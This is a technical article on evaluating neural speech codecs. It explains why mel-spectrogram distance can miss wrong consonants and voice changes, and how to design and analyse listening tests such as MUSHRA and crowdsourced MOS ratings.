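| Tenth harmonic, 2,000 Hz | 100 Hz | 84 Hz | 1.2 |
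| Formant at 500 Hz | 15 Hz | 37 Hz | 0.4 |
| Formant at 3,000 Hz | 90 Hz | 115 Hz | 0.8 |

The pitch change barely moves the lowest harmonic, so anyone looking for it at the bottom of the spectrogram would probably miss it. The higher harmonics move further, and the mel bands are narrow enough to separate a 200 Hz voice's harmonics up to about 2,500 Hz, so the change is visible in the middle of the spectrogram. A man with a pitch of 100 Hz has harmonics twice as close together, which start to merge at about 900 Hz, so fewer separate harmonics show the change.

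Both formants move by less than one mel band. The shift still shows in the spectrogram, because a formant is a broad peak and moving it changes the energy on both of its slopes. But the changes are small, and small, consistent changes like these are part of what distinguishes one voice from another.

Timing can also be lost if the frames are too far apart. *Next Tokens Denoising for Speech Synthesis* (2025) tests three vocoders, networks that turn mel spectrograms into sound, at 25, 20 and 16 frames a second. As the frame rate fell, the speech resembled the original speaker less and the WER rose. A neural codec with only 12.5 frames a second beat the 16-frame vocoder on both measures, so the low frame rate alone didn't cause the decline. The paper attributes it to the Fourier transform treating the sound within a frame as steady, which is a poor approximation when frames are long. At 16 frames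 a second, frames are 62.5 milliseconds apart, which is longer than many consonants last. With the usual spacing of about 10 milliseconds, even a 40-millisecond consonant gets about four frames.

### The words and the voice are still there

A mel spectrogram retains enough information for speech recognition, since many recognisers have no other input. The network in Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, receives audio only as a log mel spectrogram with 80 bands (128 in the third version of its large model), a 25-millisecond window and a 10-millisecond step. Codec researchers compute mel distances with similar settings. ECAPA-TDNN, a common speaker-embedding network, takes 80 mel-cepstral coefficients per frame. These are also computed from the log mel values, and mel-cepstral distortion compares coefficients of the same kind.

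So when Whisper correctly transcribes a reconstruction as "goat", it detects the wrong consonant from a mel spectrogram, the same kind of data that a mel distance averages over. The same is true when ECAPA-TDNN places the reconstruction far from the original speaker. The mel distance was low because it averages the differences between the spectrograms, not because the spectrograms were the same.

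A recogniser can be very accurate with a mel spectrogram as its only input. When Yi and Kim transcribed uncoded recordings with Whisper, which uses mel spectrograms, it got under 1% of words wrong. Models that take the waveform as input, such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, should have an advantage if mel spectrograms leave out much that a recogniser needs, but Whisper did better than wav2vec 2.0. Whisper was trained on far more speech, so this comparison doesn't show which input is better.

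Speech synthesis provides further evidence that an 80-band mel spectrogram can preserve almost every word. Langman and colleagues also trained a text-to-speech system that predicts such a spectrogram from text, which HiFi-GAN then turns into sound. A recogniser's WER was 2.52% on this speech and 2.25% on real recordings, each with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Synthetic speech tends to be clearly pronounced, so this is an easier test than a mumbled phone call.

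Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruct! Don't Encode*, note that codecs trained to reproduce mel spectrograms often fail to keep speech intelligible. They point out that a mel loss of zero would guarantee the same intelligibility as the original, but the size of a nonzero loss doesn't directly reflect intelligibility. No codec reaches zero at a useful bit rate, so intelligibility depends on where the remaining error falls, which an average doesn't show.

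### How an average hides a wrong consonant

A mel distance gives every frame and every band the same weight. Randomly shuffling the differences between two spectrograms across frames and bands would leave the distance unchanged, but it would change a recogniser's output a lot, because that output depends on which bands differ, when, and in which direction.

Consider two invented reconstructions of "Leave the coat by the door". With 24,000 samples a second and a new frame every 256 samples, the two-second sentence has 188 frames. In the first reconstruction, three frames (32 milliseconds) contain the wrong consonant and have an average distance of 1.0 from the original. The other 185 frames have ordinary codec error, with a distance of 0.30. The mel distance for the clip is

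(3 × 1.0 + 185 × 0.30) / 188 = 0.311

The second reconstruction has every word right but is slightly blurred throughout, so each of its 188 frames has a mel distance of 0.33. Its overall distance is also 0.33, which ranks it below the reconstruction with the wrong word, "goat".

The three wrong frames would need an average distance of 2.18 to bring the first clip up to 0.33. If the spectrogram uses base-10 logarithms of magnitude, every band would have to be wrong by a factor of about 150, far more than the difference between two similar consonants. Longer clips make the problem worse. The same three wrong frames in a ten-second clip give a distance of 0.302, almost exactly what it would be with no wrong word.

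Three frames is a realistic length for this kind of error. The sentence has about 15 speech sounds in two seconds, or roughly 130 milliseconds each, but the part that distinguishes two words can be much shorter than a whole sound. "Coat" and "goat" both begin with the back of the tongue blocking the air and then releasing it in a burst. The main difference is that in "goat" the vocal folds start vibrating soon after the burst, while in "coat" a puff of breath comes first and the vibration starts some 50 milliseconds later.

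A changed voice is a different case, because it lasts for the whole clip. Averaging over time doesn't dilute it, but averaging over the bands does. Suppose that the 3% rise in the woman's formants alters the level of four bands around each of four formants, by 0.25 each. In a spectrogram of 80 bands, those changes add at most

(16 × 0.25) / 80 = 0.05

to the mel distance. A speaker-embedding network can pick up such a change because it appears in the same direction in vowel after vowel. The mel distance ignores direction. Sixteen bands that are wrong in a different way in every frame would add just as much.

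Lee and colleagues tackle this by changing what the codec's training compares. They pass the original x and the reconstruction x̂ through Φ, a network trained to represent speech, and add a loss for the difference between its outputs:

loss = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̂)‖₁

This loss sums absolute differences, as a mel distance does, but over features that change more when a speech sound changes. They report that adding it makes speech more intelligible at every bit rate they tried. The result shows that training a codec on mel distance leaves word errors that a more suitable comparison can reduce. It doesn't by itself show that the mel spectrogram held the evidence that mel distance missed, because their network reads the waveform.

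### Differences that listeners don't hear

Mel distance can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by penalising changes that make no difference to a listener.

Timing is one example. Suppose a third reconstruction gets the consonant right and is otherwise as good as the first, but stretches the vowel of "leave" by one frame, about 11 milliseconds. Every later sound then starts one frame late. This hardly matters within a steady vowel, because neighbouring frames are alike. But at each of the dozen or so boundaries between sounds in the rest of the sentence, a frame of one sound lines up with a frame of another. If those 12 frames have a distance of 1.0 and the other 176 have a distance of 0.30, the mel distance is (12 × 1.0 + 176 × 0.30)/188, or 0.345.

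| Invented reconstruction | Says "coat"? | Mel distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong consonant for three frames | no | 0.311 |
| Slight blur throughout | yes | 0.330 |
| One frame late after the first vowel | yes | 0.345 |

The only clip with a wrong word has the best score. Trimming the start of the file wouldn't fix the third clip, because it begins on time. Yi and Kim warn that the related quality metrics PESQ and WARP-Q are also inaccurate when the two files are misaligned in time.

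The hiss of an "s" is another example, because its speckled pattern in a spectrogram is random. If the woman said the same "s" twice with her mouth in the same position, the speckles would fall in different places, but nobody would hear a difference. In steady random noise, the energy at one frequency follows an exponential distribution, and the natural logarithms of two independent values differ by 2 ln 2 on average. In base-10 logarithms of magnitude, this difference is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. So in a mel band narrow enough to hold one frequency, two stretches of the same hiss are on average as far apart as a recording and a copy at half the amplitude.

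If the reconstruction instead had an even haze at the best constant level, the average difference would be only 0.21. Wider bands average several frequencies, which lowers both numbers, but fresh hiss still scores about 40% worse than haze. A codec can therefore lower its mel distance by smoothing the texture out of an "s", a fault listeners can hear. This may be partly why Mimi sounded better to listeners when its designers trained it without the mel loss.

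In Langman and colleagues' listening test, too, a 38% lower mel distance brought no improvement that listeners noticed. HiFi-GAN, working from uncompressed mel spectrograms, had by far the lowest mel distance, 0.071, but also the lowest rating, 3.71. The waveform codec with FSQ had a distance of 0.114 and a rating of 3.89. Most of the rating differences between codecs were not statistically significant, although listeners showed a small preference against HiFi-GAN and the waveform codec with RVQ.

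### Reading words from a spectrogram

Inspecting a spectrogram by eye avoids averaging away a wrong consonant, but the evaluator can still miss it. A column in a two-column research paper is about 85 millimetres wide. If a two-second spectrogram fills the column, a 40-millisecond consonant is 1.7 millimetres wide. If the clip lasts ten seconds, the consonant is only a third of a millimetre wide. Differences in amplitude are also hard to see, because a spectrogram typically covers about 70 dB from the darkest to the brightest shade. Doubling the amplitude adds 6 dB, which moves the colour by less than a tenth of the scale.

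Identifying speech sounds from a spectrogram is hard, even when the picture is large and clear. According to the thesis *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*, attempts in 1973 and 1974 had limited success. Experiments published in 1980 then showed that spectrograms contain enough information for an expert to identify most speech sounds. Victor Zue, a speech scientist who had practised extensively, wrote broad phonetic transcriptions without knowing which words were present. His transcriptions agreed with those of a panel of phoneticians 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the scoring. Listeners who transcribed nonsense names in sentences did only slightly better, at over 90%.

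These spectrograms had evenly spaced frequencies instead of mel bands, so they showed more detail above 1,000 Hz. With that caveat, the results support the same conclusion as those from the recognisers, that a sufficiently skilled reader can find the evidence in the spectrogram.

Few people have that skill. In another experiment, five students on a graduate speech course that had included some spectrogram reading labelled five unknown sentences. Their first choice was right for about half of the speech sounds, and their second or third choice for another 30%. A speech scientist with long practice got about 85% right, also with three choices counted. With practice, the time needed fell from 12 seconds a sound to 3. At 3 seconds a sound, reading the two-second sentence "Leave the coat by the door" would take about 45 seconds.

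*Seeing isn't Hearing* (Loakman, James and Lin, 2025) reports a more recent test with synthetic recordings of single English words. A trained phonetician who co-wrote the paper looked at the spectrogram and waveform of 100 words, chose each word from four options, and got 75% right, where guessing would give 25%. A speech recogniser given the audio transcribed 87.56% of the test words exactly, without any options to choose from. Open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, scored close to chance.

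The 75% figure is optimistic for anyone who checks codecs by eye. Loakman and colleagues excluded options that were too similar to the right answer, such as "sheer" and "cheer", because models in early tests could exploit these pairs without looking at the image. Their rule would also have excluded "coat" and "goat", which share two of their three sounds. A codec's wrong words are likely to be this close to the right ones. A codec evaluator has an advantage over the phonetician because they can compare the spectrogram with the original's, without having to name the word. But ordinary codec error produces differences everywhere, and the evaluator has to judge which of them matter.

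### The voiceprint dispute

Courts once considered whether people can recognise a speaker from a spectrogram. In 1962, Lawrence Kersta published an article in *Nature* on "voiceprint identification", a name that suggests fingerprints. He trained eight high-school students for a week and had them sort spectrograms of common words by speaker. Each test had four spectrograms from each of 5, 9 or 12 speakers. The students made errors in about 1% of cases, and police forces and prosecutors began to use the technique.

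Critics objected that sorting spectrograms is much easier than identifying a speaker. The students knew how many speakers there were and how many spectrograms belonged to each, and every spectrogram had a match. An investigator with a recording of an unknown caller has none of this information, and the caller may not be among the suspects.

Later experiments gave much worse results. Young and Campbell (1967) trained ten people from a speech pathology department to match spectrograms of words from five speakers. They got 78% right when the speakers had said the words in isolation, but only 37% when the same words came from sentences, where neighbouring sounds alter them. Guessing would have given 20%. The training lasted at most two and a half hours, which may explain part of the gap with Kersta's results. Kenneth Stevens and colleagues had six people match voices by listening to recordings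 and by looking at spectrograms. Listening was more accurate, with an error rate of 6% against 21% for spectrograms in one version of the test.

By 1966, a committee of the Acoustical Society of America was concerned that courts had admitted voiceprints based on claims nobody had evaluated scientifically. It asked several members, including Stevens, to review the question, which led to *Speaker Identification by Speech Spectrograms* (Denes, Bolt and colleagues, 1970). The FBI later requested a fuller study, and a committee of eight experts produced the National Research Council's *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification* (1979).

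Koenig, an FBI agent, summarised the committee's findings for police. The committee accepted that a spectrogram contains some information about who is speaking, but found that voices differ fundamentally from fingerprints because a person never says a word in exactly the same way twice. Examiners listened to the recordings and looked at the spectrograms, and their accuracy varied widely with the voices, the recording conditions, the equipment and their own skill. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few of the conditions that occur in real cases. The committee took no position on using the method in court, but it advised "great caution" and said any testimony should explain the method's limits.

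Comparing a reconstruction with its original is easier than this in one respect, because both contain the same performance of the same sentence and natural variation between performances doesn't interfere. But sharing a performance also makes a close match less informative about the speaker. Two women saying "coat" produce broadly similar spectrograms because the word is the same, and a codec that preserves the word, pitch and timing will produce a spectrogram very like the original even if it has made the voice somewhat younger. The similarity comes mostly from what was said and how fast, while the speaker's identity depends on small shifts like those worked out above.

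### Mel distance beside word and speaker errors

In *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, Tseng and Harwath (2025) measured mel distance, PESQ, word errors and speaker errors on the same audiobook recordings. They tested five neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC, SpeechTokenizer, HiFi-Codec and FreqCodec). They used Whisper to measure word error rate (WER) and ECAPA-TDNN to measure the equal error rate (EER) for speaker verification. They also checked whether emotion survived, using an emotion classifier on a separate set of acted recordings.

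They added reverberation, or mixed in everyday background noise or white noise at various levels, before passing the speech through each codec. Noise makes recognition harder even without a codec, so they also scored the noisy recordings directly. A codec is robust if its output scores nearly as well as those uncoded recordings.

At the highest bit rates, the measures largely agreed. DAC lost the least across noise types and metrics, EnCodec and FreqCodec were competitive, and SpeechTokenizer and HiFi-Codec were clearly more vulnerable. Such agreement is expected when codecs differ a lot, because a codec that badly damages the spectrum will probably also harm the words and the voice, and the damage will show up in almost any metric.

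In severe noise, PESQ scores for all the codecs converged on a similar value, while WER, EER and emotion accuracy still differed notably between them. PESQ alone would have given no reason to prefer one codec for noisy calls, even though some lost many more words than others. Tseng and Harwath don't discuss mel distance separately here, so this is direct evidence only about PESQ. But mel distance, like PESQ, compares the sound of the two recordings without checking which words were said.

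Codec rankings can also depend on bit rate and noise. At 3 kbps, EnCodec preserved words, speakers and emotion better than DAC in most kinds of noise, although DAC was the most robust codec at its highest bit rate. At similar bit rates, the quality of HiFi-Codec and EnCodec on clean speech did not reliably predict how well they performed in noise.

Even DAC's errors depended on the type of noise. Heavy background noise mainly caused word errors, while reverberation made its output less faithful to the speaker and the emotion. A single distance could rise by the same amount in both cases, so an evaluator would need the separate error rates to tell whether the codec had changed the words or the voice.

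Tseng and Harwath also played tones of steadily rising frequency through the codecs to see which frequencies each one strengthened or weakened. DAC, EnCodec and FreqCodec were stable between 100 and 2,000 Hz, the range that contains most of the energy in vowels. HiFi-Codec and SpeechTokenizer fluctuated there, which Tseng and Harwath suggest may distort speech sounds and raise the WER. Mel distance is fairly well suited to detecting this fault, because about half of the 80 mel bands below 8 kHz are in that range and the fluctuations affect every frame. It is much less suited to detecting errors in a codec that has a nearly perfect frequency response but occasionally produces a wrong consonant.

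## Running a listening test for sound quality

Mel distance can rise when nobody hears a difference and stay low when a word has changed, so a claim that a codec sounds good needs evidence from a listening test. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, publishes procedures for most of the listening tests in use. The tests differ mainly in what listeners can compare a clip with, which affects how small a fault they can notice and whether they can notice a changed word at all.

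### Choosing a test

| Test | What the listener hears | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating (gives a MOS) | One clip, without the original | How good is the quality, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent)? |
| Degradation rating (DCR) | The original, then the reconstruction | How annoying is the degradation, from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (inaudible)? |
| MUSHRA | The labelled original and up to 12 unlabelled versions of the same clip | How good is each version, from 0 to 100? |
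| MUSHRA-1S | The labelled original and three unlabelled versions: one codec, the anchor and a copy of the original | How good is each version, from 0 to 100? |
| BS.1116 | The labelled original (A), then B and C, one of which is the original and the other the reconstruction | How impaired are B and C compared with A, from 1.0 (very annoying) to 5.0 (imperceptible)? |
| ABX | Two different versions, A and B, and a copy of one of them, X | Is X the same as A or B? |

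An absolute rating is the simplest choice. Listeners rate each clip on its own, so a test can include any number of codecs and doesn't need an original recording. ITU (2003) labels the five points of the scale bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, and the average rating is the mean opinion score (MOS). The scale works least well for the best codecs, because a listener who has given one codec a 5 can't rate a better one higher, and without the original they may not notice a slight loss of brightness.

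In a degradation rating, the listener also hears the original. Lechler (2025), in *A Comprehensive Listening Test Battery for ML Audio Codec Evaluation*, lists the five answers: the degradation is inaudible, audible but not annoying, slightly annoying, annoying or very annoying. This test also suits noisy recordings, because the listener judges only what the codec has added. A variant called comparison category rating hides which clip is the original. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, describe playing the two clips in random order and having the listener rate the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The ratings can therefore show when a system has improved its input. *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) suggests absolute ratings for a general judgement and either two-clip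 method for subtle differences.

MUSHRA stands for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". It lets the listener compare codecs with each other as well as with the original. Two codecs that both sound slightly worse than the original can be hard to rank from separate ratings, but they are easier to rank when the listener can switch between them. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the MUSHRA standard, recommends at most 12 versions of each clip. The test suits codecs with clearly audible faults, and scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most are above 80, the clips may have been too easy, the listeners too inexperienced, or the codecs too good for this test.

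*MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) proposes rating one codec at a time for large comparisons and for tracking codecs over a long period. The original and the anchor stay the same, so developers can add a codec later without repeating the whole test. However, listeners can't compare two codecs directly, which makes the smallest differences harder to detect.

When a codec's output is almost indistinguishable from the original, a test must first establish that listeners can hear any difference. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), usually cited as BS.1116, does this by making the listener grade two clips, B and C, without knowing which is the original. The original should get a 5.0, so a listener who repeatedly grades it below the other clip can't hear the fault. ITU calls for expert listeners and suggests no more than 10 to 15 trials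 in a session.

An ABX test shows whether a difference is audible but doesn't measure how bad it is. Someone who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right on each trial. In 16 trials, they get 12 or more right about 4% of the time, so 12 is a reasonable threshold. Some papers use the name for a different test. *VoCodec* (2026) reports an "ABX" test in which listeners heard pairs of clips and said which had better quality, or that they had no preference. An even split in such a test could mean that listeners heard no difference, or that they heard one and disagreed about which clip was better.

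### Setting up a MUSHRA test

The first step is to choose the clips. The ITU recommends clips of about 10 seconds and no more than 12, because listeners tend to judge longer ones by the beginning, the end or one passage they replay. It suggests using about 1.5 times as many clips as codecs, and at least five. A small group of experts should pick clips that are hard to encode, since easy ones may hide real differences between codecs.

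Clips can also be selected at random. *GS-Codec* (2026), a neural audio codec paper, used ten clips from ten speakers, selected randomly and without looking at any codec's scores. Difficult clips are better for showing whether two codecs differ, but random clips show more fairly how they compare on ordinary speech. Random selection also prevents developers from choosing clips that flatter their own codec. If experts choose the clips, the ITU requires them to consider all the codecs under test and document how they chose.

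Each clip then needs anchors, deliberately degraded versions that give listeners a common idea of poor quality. ITU specifies two copies of the original, one with everything above 3.5 kHz removed and one with everything above 7 kHz removed. These may not suit neural codecs. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) describes a pilot in which listeners found it hard to weigh the muffled sound of a filtered anchor against the different faults of the codecs. The researchers switched to anchors made with Opus at 6 kbps, which have coding faults. ITU also says that anchors should preferably have faults similar to those being tested.

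One of the unlabelled versions is a copy of the original, called the hidden reference. Under ITU's sample instructions, listeners must give at least one version of every clip a score of 100, because one of them is the original. A listener who can't identify it probably can't hear the smaller codec faults either.

Before giving any ratings that count, listeners train by hearing the full range of quality in the test and practising with the software. The order of the clips and the positions of the versions should vary at random between listeners. If everyone heard the same order, the effect of fatigue could look like a difference between codecs. The test is double-blind, so neither the listener nor the person running the session knows which version is which. The ITU suggests that the software should let listeners move only the slider for the version they are hearing, so that they don't score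 the wrong one.

### Excluding unreliable listeners

The ITU's rules exclude any listener who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the clips, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them. In a test with ten clips, two mistakes of the same kind are enough to exclude a listener. If more than a quarter of the listeners score the anchor above 90 on the same clip, the filter probably made too little difference to that clip, and nobody should be excluded because of it.

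In the *GS-Codec* listening test, unpaid volunteers gave the hidden original, an exact copy of the reference, an average of only 78.6, about 21 points below a perfect score. They may have been unable to hear the codec's faults, or may not have understood the scale. Their average of 77.7 for one version of the codec, at 5.8 kbps, is therefore weak evidence that it sounds almost as good as the original.

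Excluding listeners can also bias a test. ITU says that removing people because their ratings disagree with the average is never justifiable, since they may be hearing a fault that others miss. It accepts excluding listeners who can't identify the original. Experimenters should fix the exclusion rules before anyone sees the results, because they could otherwise choose rules that favour one codec.

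*LILAC* (2026), which presents a neural speech codec, documents its online test unusually well. Forty listeners rated nine clips, each in eight versions: five codecs, two anchors and the hidden original. The panel cost $136.62. To stay in the results, a listener had to complete every rating, rate the worse anchor below the original in two special trials, and avoid giving every codec the same score. All 40 passed. These rules catch people who click at random, but they're more lenient than the ITU's and don't show that the listeners could hear small faults.

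### Comparing two codecs

Listeners use the scale differently. One may score everything between 70 and 90, and another between 40 and 80. In a MUSHRA test, every listener rates every codec, so the analysis can remove this variation by using the difference between each listener's scores for two codecs.

Suppose eight listeners rate codecs A and B, and each number below is a listener's average over all the clips.

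| Listener | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codec A | 72 | 65 | 80 | 58 | 77 | 69 | 84 | 61 | 70.75 |
| Codec B | 66 | 62 | 71 | 55 | 70 | 67 | 76 | 59 | 65.75 |
| A − B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5.00 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

d̄ ± t · s/√n

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of listeners. The squared deviations of the eight differences from 5 add up to 56, so s = √(56/7) = 2.83 and s/√n = 2.83/√8 = 1.0. For eight listeners, the value of t in standard tables is 2.36. The interval is 5 ± 2.4, or from 2.6 to 7.4 points in favour of A.

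If the analysis ignored who gave each rating and treated the two rows as separate groups, the interval would run from −3.7 to 13.7, which includes zero even though all eight listeners preferred A. Separate error bars for each codec also ignore who gave each rating, so a report should give the interval for the paired difference.

A sign test, which doesn't assume normally distributed differences, leads to the same conclusion. If the two codecs were equally good, each listener would be as likely to favour B as A. The chance of all eight favouring the same codec would then be 2/2⁸, or 0.8%.

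This interval covers variation between listeners but not between clips, so it doesn't show whether A would also win on other sentences. *LILAC* allowed for both in its analysis and, as a check, resampled the listeners and clips 10,000 times.

Comparing many pairs of codecs raises the chance of a false alarm. Five versions make ten pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ITU calculates that the chance of at least one is about 40%. The Holm correction reduces this risk. It orders the m p-values from smallest to largest, tests the smallest against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *LILAC* limited the problem by making only four comparisons, chosen in advance, between its own codec and each competitor. *Lightweight Neural Prediction for MDCT-Based Perceptual Audio Coding* (2026) used 17 trained listeners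 and reports differences of 6, 11 and 28 points that remained significant after a Holm correction.

The number of listeners needed depends on how much they disagree and how small a difference matters. For a margin of error of m points, it is roughly

n ≈ (2s/m)²

If listeners agree much less than in the example, and their differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, a margin of 4 points takes 25 listeners and a margin of 2 takes 100. A pilot test can provide an estimate of s. In the ITU's experience, 20 listeners are often enough under tightly controlled conditions. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of a speech synthesis contest, in which the set of significant differences stopped changing only at 30 listeners.

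Many codec papers use fewer listeners. *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* (2026) had eight experienced listeners rate eight clips, and reports a 21-point advantage over Mimi. A panel that small can detect a 21-point difference, but it would probably miss one of 2 or 3 points. Eight clips are also a narrow basis for a claim about speech in general.

### Recruiting listeners online

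Researchers can control the room, equipment and instructions in a laboratory test, but it is slow and expensive. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific provide paid listeners who use their own equipment at home. ITU's standard P.808 covers rating tests of this kind, and Naderi and Cutler have published free software for running them. The software checks each listener's hearing and surroundings. Among the ordinary clips, it also includes gold questions, which are clips with an obvious right rating, and trapping questions, which are spoken instructions to choose a particular answer.

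Naderi and Cutler repeated online a laboratory test of a telephone codec under 50 channel conditions. Their MOS values correlated with the laboratory's at 0.954, with a typical error of 0.24 points on the five-point scale. They also had five groups of listeners rate the same noise-reduction systems on five different days. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the five runs was 0.705 for submissions that passed the gold question and 0.063 for those that failed it.

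Pia's comparison of laboratory and online listeners suggests the usual checks may not be enough. In a degradation rating test, 29 people in a laboratory and 34 online rated English speech from older codecs at 2.4 to 13.2 kbps and neural codecs at 0.4 to 4.5 kbps. The online listeners used only part of the scale. They gave the original speech an average below 4 out of 5 and rated some degraded versions above it.

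Pia then kept only the listeners who answered the gold questions correctly, rated the original well above the worst anchor, and put three anchors with different amounts of added noise in the right order. Of the 34 listeners, 14 remained. The average gap between the online and laboratory ratings fell from 0.573 to 0.230 points. Their correlation was already high and rose only to 0.974. Pia concludes that an online test with about three times as many listeners is as effective as a laboratory test and still cheaper. But this is one experiment, and Pia applied the filters to the same ratings in which the problem had appeared, so the filters may work less well on a new test.

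Lechler and colleagues had MTurk workers, Prolific workers and expert listeners at Cisco rate the same 40 clips using MUSHRA. The test included two neural codecs (EnCodec and Cisco's Webex AI Codec, both at 6 kbps) and two conventional ones (Opus at 16 kbps and EVS, a telephone codec, at 6 kbps). All three groups ranked the codecs in the same order, but their detailed scores differed.

| | Prolific | MTurk |
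|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 0.95 | 0.89 and 0.90 |
| Correlation between two runs months apart | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Responses per item for stable results | about 15 | about 25 |

MTurk's scores were at least as repeatable as Prolific's, but they were further from the experts' and bunched towards the top of the scale. So repeating a test on the same platform can't show that the scores are accurate. A ranking from either platform seems reliable for codecs that differ this much, but the platform's name belongs in the results, because the same codec can score differently on another.

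Lechler and colleagues used clips averaging 6.4 seconds and advise against presenting more than six versions at once, to keep the task manageable for inexperienced listeners. They excluded listeners who, on more than a fifth of the questions in a block, rated the anchor above the hidden original or gave everything except the anchor the same score.

Recruitment can be harder in languages other than English. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, ran absolute rating tests for a contest between systems that clean up damaged speech. In the first round, 82% of the English submissions passed their reliability checks, compared with 63% of the German, 41% of the Chinese and 29% of the Japanese.

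Lechler and Balić used Prolific to compare MUSHRA-1S with MUSHRA and absolute ratings on 100 clips. Average scores for the whole set settled after about six responses per clip, though the researchers suggest 15 where precision matters. MUSHRA-1S scores came within 3.4 points of MUSHRA scores for three versions of Opus at 9 kbps, and within 0.5 points for four of Cisco's internal codecs. Absolute ratings gave broadly the same ranking in both tests but missed a difference between two of the internal codecs that the other two methods detected.

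### Why a codec's score depends on the others in the test

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however good or bad the samples are. The same codec output may therefore get a lower rating if the other codecs in the test are excellent than if they are poor.

Cooper and Yamagishi measured how a system's ratings depend on the other systems in the test. They started with 187 speech synthesis systems, including some natural speech, that listeners had already rated in one large test, then ran four new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. The top 11 received no ratings of 1 in the original test, but many when listeners heard only those 11. The largest drop in a system's MOS was 1.28 points in that test and between 0.89 and 1.11 in the other three.

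Some of that fall may be due to how Cooper and Yamagishi selected the systems. They chose ones that scored high in the first test, and some of those scores were probably partly luck, which wouldn't repeat. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why systems that had received no ratings of 1 then received so many. An earlier study they cite avoids this selection problem. Listeners rated three systems from a 2013 contest again, alongside four modern ones, and the older systems scored a full point lower but stayed in the same order.

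Testing systems within a narrow range of quality can also be useful. Among the top 11 systems, the original test found significant differences between two pairs, while a test of those 11 alone found them between 25 pairs. With no bad systems to rate, listeners could use the lower part of the scale to separate the good ones. The drawback is that this makes small differences look large.

MOS values from different papers are therefore not comparable. Cooper and Yamagishi point to Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser whose MOS was 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. The listeners, sentences and other details varied too, but better competing systems probably explain part of the drop. A codec developer who wants to claim an improvement over an older codec has to put both in the same test.

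Anchors reduce this effect without removing it. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of good and bad versions, although the anchors stayed the same. MUSHRA-1S removes the other codecs, but scores still depend on the anchor. When Lechler and Balić used Opus at 6 kbps as the anchor, Stable Codec at 1 kbps scored below ESC, another neural codec, at 6 kbps. A repeat gave the same order. With Opus at 9 kbps as the anchor, Stable Codec scored higher than ESC. Lechler and Balić suspect that the particular faults of the lower anchor caused the change, but they couldn't fully explain it. A close result between two codecs is more reliable if it holds with more than one anchor.

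### What a quality score can miss

In an absolute rating test, listeners never hear the original, so they can give a 5 to a clearly pronounced wrong word or a pleasant but altered voice.

This happened with real systems in the contest that Sach and colleagues analysed. They compared the speech sounds in each system's output with those in the clean recording, on a scale where 1 means identical. Of the 13 systems they list, the only purely generative one had the highest MOS for English, 3.69, and the second highest over four languages, 3.34. But it had the lowest similarity over the four languages, 0.58. The most faithful system had a similarity of 0.73 but a MOS of only 3.12. These systems had to fill in speech hidden by noise and other damage, so they may produce more wrong sounds than a codec does with a clean recording. In both cases, listeners can't detect the error without the original.

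Listeners can notice a changed word or voice when they hear the original, but their score doesn't show what they noticed. In a MUSHRA test, a single rating covers what the ITU calls "any and all detected differences", so a score of 70 could mean a slight hiss, a wrong consonant or a voice that sounds ten years younger. Listeners may also weigh these faults differently. One might take 50 points off because the word has changed to "goat", while another takes none off because the word sounds clear.

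Averaging then reduces the error's effect on the score, much as it does in a mel distance. If a codec gets a word wrong in one of 20 clips and every listener takes off 40 points for it, the codec's average falls by only 2 points, which is less than the 2.4-point margin of error in the worked example.

The number of clips is a further limit. Suppose a codec makes no word errors in 20 randomly chosen clips, and the listeners would have caught any. If p is the true share of clips with an error, the chance of finding none in 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

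p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

so an error in about 14% of clips remains compatible with the result, at 95% confidence. With nine clips, the limit is 28%. With 100 it is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. Adding listeners doesn't lower these limits, because 40 people hearing the same 20 clips have still checked only 20 clips.

The remedy is to ask listeners about the words and the speaker separately. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) did this in part, with 25 listeners and 4,000 clips from codecs and speech synthesisers. With a reference recording for comparison, listeners gave separate ratings for naturalness, speaker match and accent match. A codec that sounds natural but changes the voice can then get a high rating for naturalness and a low one for speaker match. However, the naturalness rating included pronunciation, so wrong words had no separate rating.

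The ITU advises asking only one question in each trial, because asking several at once can confuse listeners and make all the answers less reliable. It recommends asking about overall quality first. Listeners could then judge in a separate session whether the original and the reconstruction sound like the same speaker.

Listeners who have not heard the original should write down the words they hear in the reconstruction, because knowing the sentence makes it easier to hear the expected word. Lechler and Wojcicki (2026) warn in *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions* that quality tests may not easily reveal wrong speech sounds, and they add a rhyme test that checks single consonants.

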